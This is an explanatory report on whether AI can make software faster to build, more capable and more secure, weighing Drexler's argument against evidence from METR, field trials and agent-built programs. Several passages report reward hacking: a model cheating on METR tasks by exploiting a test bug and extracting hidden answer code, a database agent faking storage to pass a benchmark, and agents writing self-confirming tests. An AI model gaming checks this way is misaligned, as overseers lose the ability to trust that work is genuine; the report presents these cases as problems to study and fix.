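# Rapid Software Improvement by AI: Capability, Availability, Security and Strategic Consequences

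## The argument and the terms it uses

Software is the instructions that computers carry out, from the few thousand lines in a pacemaker to the systems that clear payments between banks. In this report, the term covers programs in general, not only the algorithms inside AI systems. For most of the history of computing, people have written software by hand, slowly and at great expense, and it has reached users with mistakes in it. In June 2024, Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, opened the essay *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* by asking what would follow if people could develop flawless software "easily, quickly, and at scale". Drexler argues that AI could make this possible, and that such software would widen what firms and states can do.

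The essay belongs to a series about what Drexler calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. Drexler's *The Platform* treats these as five overlapping stages, each of which AI could speed up. Producing another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so nearly all the time and money in software go into design, development and later adaptation. Slow software development also delays hardware, since a new factory or aircraft needs programs to run it. A software bottleneck is the step in making software that limits how fast or cheaply a team can deliver it.

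### How people build software, and why it takes so long

Suppose a hospital wants a program that books its operating theatres. Aalto University's *Software Engineering and Development Life Cycle* divides the work into six steps. In requirements analysis, the developers ask the staff what the program must do, how fast it must respond and who may see patients' names. In design, they decide on the overall structure and then the parts. In implementation, they write the code. Testing starts with single parts and ends with the hospital trying out the whole program. Deployment puts the program on the hospital's computers, and maintenance (fixing bugs, adding features) continues as long as anyone uses it. Most teams go through the steps more than once. If a surgeon sees the first version and points out that an emergency has to displace a booked operation, the developers go back to the requirements.

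The computer scientist Frederick Brooks thought that this going back and forth was the real work. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy notation and slow machines, from the essential one, which is working out a large set of interlocking concepts in exact detail. Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Programs contain few repeated parts, so their complexity grows faster than their size. They must conform to rules and interfaces that other people chose arbitrarily. Their users keep asking for changes. And nobody can draw them, because they consist of several overlapping webs of relations, such as the flow of data and the order of events. Better programming languages had raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulties, but each improvement left fewer of them to remove. Brooks concluded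 that no single development then in view would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, including AI and mathematical proofs of programs, both of which he considered.

### Why programs ship with flaws

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to finish. Real programs also store information about earlier events, which multiplies the cases. Brooks traced unreliability to program states that nobody had enumerated, and security holes to ones nobody had pictured.

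Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. This tests a larger sample of inputs, but still only a sample, so a long run without a crash does not rule out bugs. Linux Magazine's *Fuzzing and the quest for safer software* describes how Bart Miller was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when lightning garbled the characters, and many programs on the university's mainframe crashed or hung on the damaged input. Google's fuzzing team has since used AI to write and improve the small programs that feed in the data. BetaNews' *Google calls the AI fuzz to find vulnerabilities* reports that this work found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on.

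Many flaws are merely annoying, but a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a program do what its owner does not want. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the American standards institute, also covers weak procedures and internal controls, which can leave a system exposed even if its software has no flaws, for example when a clerk gives out passwords. IEEE's *Exploit* defines an exploit as a working way of using a vulnerability, typically code, data or a sequence of commands.

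The usual remedy for a flaw in a program is a patch, a change meant to remove it. Patches often come late, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists the reasons. The maker may need months to prepare a patch, or may no longer support the product and so never release one. The owner may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, test the patch first, or update other programs that interact with the patched one. Meanwhile, announcing a flaw publicly usually raises the danger, because attackers then know what to attack. No patch is available against a zero-day attack, which uses a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.

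### The five premises

Drexler's answer to this situation rests on five premises. His 2024 essay argues mainly for the first three, and the last two draw more on his other writing.

1. AI makes programs much cheaper and faster to build, and more capable.
2. Ordinary code is not trustworthy enough, but proofs can make it so, and AI makes proofs cheap.
3. People can state what they want precisely enough for the proofs to matter.
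4. Better software can replace or shield what is in use before attackers gain decisively.
5. Plentiful, secure software changes economic structure and the options of states.

When Drexler wrote, AI coding assistants suggested code to programmers quickly and cheaply, but not very reliably. He imagined a broader system in which a general model talks to the client, asks clarifying questions and passes instructions to specialised models. Those models write, criticise and test the code, while users follow progress reports and steer the work. The closest current equivalent is the coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and changes programs over many steps with little human input. Drexler did not think such a system would be enough by itself. Human-quality code is often buggy and vulnerable, and it is sometimes malicious, as when an attacker plants harmful code in a component that thousands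 of other programs reuse. Automating the usual way of writing software would produce code with the same problems, only faster.

So he turns to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. This suits AI for two reasons. A small, simple program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. And a failed attempt uses only computing time, while a successful one becomes a training example for the next model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, also expects AI to bring the technique into ordinary use. Kleppmann notes that researchers have built a verified operating-system kernel, C compiler and cryptographic protocol stack, yet working engineers seldom use the method even for medical devices and aircraft. Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* attributes this to cost and complexity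 rather than impossibility, and argues that cheap machine labour can remove such obstacles.

Brooks objected in 1987 that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the job. Drexler replies by sorting specifications according to how much work they require from people. Nobody has to explain that a program should not crash, hang or let an intruder tamper with its data, so these requirements take almost no human work. When AI rebuilds an existing system, people have little to specify because the old behaviour serves as a guide. Only new functions require people to explore and choose, and AI can help them by simulating the behaviour, pointing out side effects and suggesting alternatives. Brooks himself recommended something close to this last method, which he called rapid prototyping.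 The two disagree about how much of the world's software falls into the easier categories.

To replace existing systems, Drexler proposes that AI rebuild them from the lowest layer up rather than imitate every quirk of the old parts. The 2024 essay hardly discusses the race against attackers, but Drexler's *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* does. It argues that superintelligent AI could exploit any vulnerability, so reliable security more or less requires verified systems, and verifying systems on the scale needed requires AI to do the proving. This is a reason for defenders to hurry, but it doesn't show that they will finish in time.

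Of the five premises, the one about firms and states is the least developed in the 2024 essay, which mentions uses from AI safety to mutual trust between states but doesn't elaborate. Drexler's *Rethinking Our Options* adds that provably secure software at scale would transform the possibilities for verification and trust, and his later essays build a strategy on that claim.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

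The premises are not independent, and the conclusion does not need all five in full, so a sceptic cannot find the conclusion's probability by multiplying theirs. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

The economic part of the argument needs only the premise about cost and the economic half of the premise about consequences. If AI makes programs cheap and capable, firms can build things they could not afford before, whether or not anyone proves the code correct. Insecure software has already changed many industries.

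The claim about security needs more, though it may not need proofs. If AI testers and reviewers, together with safer programming languages, made ordinary code good enough, the conclusion would stand and formal verification would be one route among several. The conclusion could also survive a partial failure of the premise about specifications. Even if people never learned to describe new functions exactly, proofs could still rule out crashes and many kinds of intrusion. The hospital's booking system might sometimes put a patient in the wrong operating theatre, but strangers could not break into it. A failure to specify who may see or change what would be more serious, because much of security consists of such rules and they differ from one hospital to the next.

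A failure to replace old software would do the most damage. If new programs are sound but hospitals and power grids go on running the old ones, attackers with AI of their own will have many open targets. Software would still change what states can do to one another, but in the opposite direction from the one Drexler hopes for. Replacement also depends on cost, since nobody will rebuild thousands of working systems unless building is cheap. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about cost than on any other of the first four. Without the fifth premise, the others would matter to engineers but have no wider consequence.

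### A conditional argument without a timeline

Drexler gives no dates. He presents the prospects he considers as possibly long-term, "without arguing for fast or slow timelines", and says in *The Platform* that asking when comes second to asking what and whether. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the series, he calls his method conditional analysis, which means assuming that things go well and then reasoning backwards to what that would have required.

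*AI Options* expresses the method as a conditional probability. If a good future requires solutions to problems X, Y and Z, someone working on X should ask for P(X | Y, Z), the chance of solving X given that others have solved Y and Z, because work on X will not save the situation if Y or Z remains unsolved. On this view, the multiplication above is useful to a spectator predicting the outcome, rather than to someone working on X. The conditional probability is a fair guide to what is worth working on, but it does not make the whole set of solutions likely. An official with one budget, who must choose between rebuilding a power grid's software and buying backup generators, needs the overall odds as well. The essay also assumes much more than the 2024 argument does. In it, Drexler assumes that people succeed in steering superintelligent AI, on the ground that otherwise nothing else matters.

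Drexler also words some of his claims unconditionally. He wrote in 2024 that formal methods can make AI-generated code "absolutely trustworthy", although in the same essay he made this guarantee depend on a correct specification and hardware that works as intended. The later summary includes the unqualified claim that AI "will yield rock-solid systems". In a LessWrong comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader quoted that line among others and asked Drexler to substantiate his points instead of just asserting them.

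Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade, restates the claim in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He says that AI "could make software more powerful, available, and secure", and that this may be strategically important. These are separate claims, one about engineering and one about politics, and evidence for the first does little to support the second. Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler as offering a wider view of what people could build, which is not a straight prediction and not quite a prescription. He also lists questions that Drexler says little about, including which of the many effects will come first and how such a world might go badly wrong. The order matters for replacing software, because AI that finds flaws a few years before it can rebuild the systems containing them is a different prospect from AI that does both at once.

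### Two claims that sound similar

People often confuse Drexler's argument with the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and the improved AI then makes further improvements faster. "Software" here means only training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the other sources of AI progress apart from more computing power. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats this loop as one of several that could speed up AI progress.

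Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models software progress from the point when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The model holds computing power fixed. The pace of software progress first jumps, by a factor of 8 in the median case. After that, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The model gives a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation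 and does not put much faith in the specific figures.

That loop produces better AI models, whereas Drexler's subject is the programs that everyone else runs. Either improvement could happen without the other. A laboratory might make ten years of AI progress in one while banks still cleared payments with code from the 1980s. Steady improvement in AI's ability to write proofs would be enough for the change Drexler describes, even without an explosion. An explosion would bring both capable proof-writers and capable attackers sooner.

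The other, more modest claim is that AI helps programmers produce code faster. This is true, but it leaves most of the six steps unchanged. If writing code takes a fifth of the time between a request and a working product, a tool that writes it instantly makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. The work may then pile up at the next step. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay from February 2026, describes this happening in code review, where a second person reads new code. According to the essay, writing used to be slower than review, but changes now arrive faster than anyone can read them. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests, or proposed changes, at the time.

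Brooks had used the same arithmetic to question an earlier hope, object-oriented programming. He argued that it could bring a tenfold gain only if the notation it removed made up nine-tenths of the work, which he doubted. Drexler uses the same fraction in *The Bypass Principle*, where he estimates that automating 90 per cent of a production process could make human effort about ten times as productive. He also discusses the delay caused by long consultations between users and developers. Brooks thought these had to be extensive because clients cannot specify a program fully before trying some versions of it. Drexler expects AI systems to hold many of those conversations in parallel, asking questions, tracking conflicts between the answers and offering workable versions as they go.

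## How AI makes programs cheaper, faster to build and more capable

Drexler's first premise conflates three quantities that can change independently. Writing speed is how fast people or agents produce code. Delivery speed is how fast a request turns into working software that its users rely on. Capability is what the finished program can do, such as how many records a database can look up in a second. An agent might write the hospital's booking program in an afternoon, but the hospital might need four months to settle the rules, test the program and train its staff. The finished program might then plan operations no better than the old one did. Plenty of evidence shows that AI speeds up writing. The gains in delivery look smaller, and the evidence on capability comes from a handful of striking cases.

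### How long a task an agent can finish

Researchers mostly track AI programming with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They prefer it to lines of code per hour, which is a poor measure of writing speed because a longer program is not necessarily better. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, times them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

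A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

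*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about two hours for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That month, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would rise from roughly five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

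The measure began to fail at about this point. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time a person would need for them. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers scored runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the task's rules. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

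In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year. The week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

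The same proportional increase in task length can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in the length of tasks AI can complete look less impressive, but it does not explain away the past year's growth, which happened among longer tasks, where difficulty does rise steadily with length.

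A more serious doubt is that everyday programming is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear goals, and can mostly be marked by a computer. The people who set the human times were also new to the material, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knew the project might need far less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own agents at work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

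Critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate. The 80 per cent threshold is also demanding, and the agents look better against one closer to 50 per cent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46 per cent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Those tasks are still far shorter than a week. The agents' results were also uneven in the same data. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

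Tasks that call for judgment show a similar gap. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and its staff found none good enough. According to Faisal, the staff had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but now rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". So agents write well-defined programs far faster than people, but their advantage shrinks when the goal is vague or the project has a long history.

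### Large programs written by agents

Cockroach Labs, a database company, used AI agents to work on MOLT, its tool for moving customers' data over from other databases. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes the agents' pipeline, which is modelled on a teaching hospital. "Triage nurses" sort the requests, "fellows" do the work, "review attendings" check it and "discharge nurses" release it. Each role is an AI agent with its own instructions. The agents must have a plan approved before they write code. Between a Wednesday evening and a Friday afternoon in April 2026, MOLT gained support for IBM's Db2, an old and intricate database, which took more than ten thousand lines of code.

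Over five months the pipeline handled more than a million lines of code, and the company had to reverse only seven changes. That number is low, but it comes from the company itself and counts only mistakes serious enough to undo, not bugs that a later change fixed or that nobody has found yet. Storm and Shamim do not report a cost.

A single developer had a rougher time building a data platform, as the blog post *Floe Hits Alpha* describes. An AI wrote every line, and the developer supplied the architecture, design and reviews. Despite 18 months' experience of AI-assisted coding, the developer found the first six weeks "brutal". The agents interpreted the same specification differently on different days. They also wrote tests that passed only because the same agent had written both the test and the code.

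The clearest figures on cost come from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), in which Liu, Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley had AI agents build key-value stores. These simple databases save a value under a name and return it on request. Building a good one used to take a doctoral thesis, a large open-source project or a permanent team at a company. The agents built a complete store for a median of $63. Each store ran on a single machine, so the agents did not have to solve the difficult problem of keeping several computers in agreement.

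Computing bills can be large even when each program is cheap, because a lower price can lead people to ask for more programs. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 of computing costs on coding agents in a day.

### Delivery speed in trials and in the field

The best-known experiment on how AI affects delivery is now dated. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, reports an early-2025 trial in which 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects supplied 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent. They did spend less time writing code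 with AI, but they spent more than the time saved on writing prompts, waiting for output, and checking and correcting it.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026, listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join and others held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The true gain was probably larger than the measured one, but the trial cannot show by how much.

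Other field experiments had found gains even with early tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials at three companies with almost 5,000 developers and found that those who had an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most, which fits METR's result for veterans who already knew their code well.

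*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports more recent data on the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users now run three or more agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents and chatbots produced more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025.

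OpenAI recognizes, though, that producing text is not the same as producing working software. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress will probably lag behind these figures because research has many other bottlenecks. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI's own work was probably behind most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

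Developers spend some of the time AI saves them on reviewing and reworking its code. METR also asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that they would have rejected about half, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. A team that keeps half of its agents' changes has to read two for every one it uses, and may have to fix security flaws in those it keeps. This extra work has contributed to OpenClaw's backlog of proposed changes.

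### Why faster writing is not faster delivery

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a machine with many processors becomes when only part of its work speeds up, and the same arithmetic applies to any process with several steps. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time between request and delivery, and agents make it ten times faster. Coding then takes 3 per cent of the original time, the other work still takes 70 per cent, and the whole process becomes 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times as fast. If agents speed up 90 per cent of the work tenfold, the whole process becomes 5.3 times as fast.

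| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

If agents only write code, improving them soon does little to speed up delivery. Where writing code takes 30 per cent of delivery time, a tenfold speedup cuts it to just 4 per cent of the time that remains, so a second tenfold speedup would make delivery less than 4 per cent faster. Having agents do a larger share of the work would help far more. To double the overall pace, they would have to speed up about 56 per cent of the work tenfold.

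The formula assumes that the other steps don't change, but they often do. Suppose review was 15 per cent of the original time and doubles because there is twice as much code to read. The total time is then 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.88 of the original, so delivery is only 1.14 times as fast. A few more checks and corrections would make the work slower than it was without AI, as happened to the developers in METR's 2025 study. But the other steps can also shrink. If a working version takes an afternoon and costs a few dollars, a hospital can try three booking programs in a week instead of arguing over a document for two months.

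### Brooks's argument and the reply to it

AI might not speed up every part of programming, because some of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Brooks called this essential difficulty, as distinct from accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools, such as having to remember how a programming language handles dates. Deciding whether a hospital's scheduling program should let a child's broken arm displace a planned hip operation is an essential difficulty, and no programming language makes that decision easier.

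Agents now design programs as well as write code. The Berkeley team's system, Jitskit, starts from short descriptions of what the database must do, what machine it runs on and what traffic to expect. One agent proposes a design, another turns it into code, and a third reads the code and the test results and explains what to try next. Over many rounds, they change the program's basic structure as well as its settings. Brooks counted this sort of design as essential work. Cockroach Labs' engineers in effect did the same when they made agents produce plans for review. The AI in Drexler's proposal would also work out the requirements with the client.

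This reply refutes the idea that design is always human work, but another part of Brooks's argument still holds, because an agent can design well and still not know what people want. The Berkeley team asked for a database with "8 GB memory budget". The first working version used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. Any human engineer would have left some room for the work, so nobody had thought to ask for it. Once the team added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent of the memory free. It had been able to do this from the start but hadn't known that people wanted it.

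In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) expect this to be typical. They argue that as writing code gets cheap, the limits on software projects will be human judgment about what is wanted and tests realistic enough to predict how a program behaves in use. Both take time that a faster agent doesn't save. A realistic trial of hospital software takes weeks because it has to cover both busy and quiet periods.

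How much delivery speeds up therefore depends on the project. If agents only write the code, a speedup of about 1.4 times is the most to expect. If they also design, test and install it, and the client knows what they want, five times or more is plausible, and the speedup on Cockroach Labs' two-day addition may well have been more than five times. The averages so far, from a fifth less time in METR's second trial to a doubled pace at Anthropic, are much closer to the bottom of this range. They may be out of date, since the tools in METR's trial were a year older than today's and the horizon has grown about tenfold since.

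### What the finished programs can do

AI can also improve the program itself, by finding a better method or by fitting a known method more closely to the machine. An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which freed on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

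The Berkeley databases show bigger gains from a different source. Established products such as RocksDB and Redis must serve every customer, so they include features that any one customer may never need. Jitskit built each database for a single purpose. Liu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of traffic, memory and guarantees, and their databases beat the best existing product on all 18, by up to 4.6 times. A database built for one kind of traffic may do badly on another, but the team answers that the owner can have a new one made for $63 whenever the traffic changes.

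Agents have made similar gains on compression software. In lean-zip, they repeatedly rewrote a compressor while a proof checker verified that every file could still be recovered exactly. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, a fast language. Other well-tuned libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

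#### The RSA records

An RSA public key, which protects messages and websites, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can break the key. From 2020, the public record for factoring one of the official challenge numbers was 829 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of its coding agent Devin, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

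By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size, an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of data-centre processors. The advance here was in engineering. People could already have ported the software to new hardware, but the work is skilled and tedious, and agents made it cheap enough for someone to do it.

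#### The Fourier transform

OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform changed the mathematics instead. The transform takes a list of *n* measurements, such as samples of a sound, and calculates the strength of each frequency. Phones, medical scanners and image formats all rely on it. Computing it directly takes about *n*² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps, which is about 50,000 times fewer for a million measurements.

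For decades nobody could do essentially better. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Most experts had thought *n* log *n* the best possible for multiplication, according to an October note by David Harvey. On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the transform in the linear-circuit model, which counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The answer is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, and no method in that model can use fewer. The proof checker Lean has accepted the proof, as Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*

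For a list of 2²⁰ measurements, just over a million, the old method takes about 2²⁰ × 20, or 21 million, steps, because the logarithm of 2²⁰ is 20. The new method uses the square root of 20, about 4.5, so it takes about 2²⁰ × 4.5, or 4.7 million, steps. The old method therefore takes about 4.5 times as many steps as the new one, and this ratio grows very slowly with the length of the list. A tenfold reduction would need a logarithm of 100, and so a list of 2¹⁰⁰ measurements, which is more than all the computers on Earth could store.

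Even the figure of 4.5 leaves out a fixed multiplier, as formulas of this kind do, and that multiplier depends on the details of the method. If the new algorithm needs five operations wherever the old one needs one, it takes 23 million steps on this list, more than the old one. The count also leaves out most of what makes a real program slow. A modern processor can often do arithmetic faster than memory can supply the numbers, but the linear-circuit model ignores the time spent fetching them. Programmers have spent half a century arranging the old method so that it reads memory in order and does many sums at once. A method with fewer but more scattered operations could easily run slower, and it might also magnify rounding errors.

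The two famous results of the autumn affect capability in opposite ways. The RSA records made the known method practical, without changing it, at sizes nobody had publicly managed before. The Fourier result overturned what experts believed about the method, but it may never make a phone or a scanner faster.

### The database that stopped storing data

The Berkeley team also found that a faster program can be worse. In one run, Jitskit made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then the speed jumped roughly sixfold. The new version passed every test, but a team member who was surprised by the jump read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that looks up stored values.

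The test used a standard benchmark that fills the database with artificial values. It calculates each value from its key (the name under which the database stores it) and a small starting number called a seed. The agent's new version stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test read it. The results matched the original values byte for byte. The new version was faster because it saved space. One of the team's specifications requires 250 million values of 100 bytes each within 8 GB of memory. The full values take 25 GB, so most of them have to be kept on a slower disk, while the seeds take 4 GB and fit in memory.

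The program would have been useless with real data, since nobody can calculate a customer's address from the customer's number. Another version similarly relied on the test keys being consecutive whole numbers, which it used directly as positions in a table. If the keys had been names or scattered numbers, different entries would have been stored in the same position, and the database would have returned wrong answers without warning.

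Liu and colleagues responded by changing the tests. Values should contain randomness that the agent cannot see, and the test should restart the database to check that the data are still there. They also added an agent that regularly inspects the code for such tricks and writes a new test for each one it finds. Krentsel and colleagues point out that better test data alone would not have corrected the written requirements, which still did not include storage. Several of them had built Jitskit, and they admit they never thought to write down that a database must store the values its users supply.

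## How secure AI-written code is without proofs

Requirements often omit security rules, just as the Berkeley team's omitted storage, and attackers look for these gaps. Drexler's second premise starts with the claim that automating ordinary development produces code with the ordinary flaws, only sooner. Whether the evidence supports this claim depends on how secure the code has to be.

### Three strengths of "secure"

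The weakest standard for secure code is that it passes a scanner, a tool that automatically searches for patterns that are usually dangerous. A stronger standard is that the program resists a skilled attacker who has time and may use it in unintended ways. The strongest is a proof that the program is free of a whole class of flaw for every possible input, though the proof does not cover other classes.

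A program can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a public web application whose login page asks for an email address and a password. The program looks up the account with that address and logs the visitor in without checking the password. A comment in the code reminds the developer to add the check once the user table has a password field, but nobody did, so an attacker can log in with only a customer's email address. A scanner would flag little, since the code contains no dangerous command and the lookup may be safe. Even a proof that visitors cannot inject commands into the database would not reveal the flaw, because it would not cover the missing password check.

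### Veracode's tests

The longest-running tests of AI-written code measure only the first standard. Veracode, which runs them, sells code scanners and an AI tool for fixing flaws, so it gains if the results worry customers. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each task gives the model part of a program, with a comment describing a missing function that the model has to write. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Veracode's own scanner marks the answers.

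Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported in July that more than 100 models had passed 56 per cent of its security tests on average, compared with 55 per cent in the first report a year before. Nearly all of the code compiled. Models had become far better at programming in that year, but the security of the code they wrote by default had hardly changed. The test prompts do not mention security, and the models work without the tools that let a coding agent run its program and correct it.

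The average hides large differences between types of flaw. The July figures below come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October figures come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's detailed analysis of the autumn results.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
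| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | A visitor types a database command into a form, and the database runs it | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A visitor's text forges entries in the program's record of events | 12% | 12.6% |

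Vonk attributes the one visible gain, in preventing cross-site scripting, to the kind of repair each flaw needs. The fix for cross-site scripting is nearly always a standard function that treats the visitor's text as plain text, and modern web tools apply it by default. A model can learn this from recent code. No single function prevents log injection. The programmer has to trace the visitor's text through several functions, and perhaps a database, to find out whether it reaches the log unfiltered.

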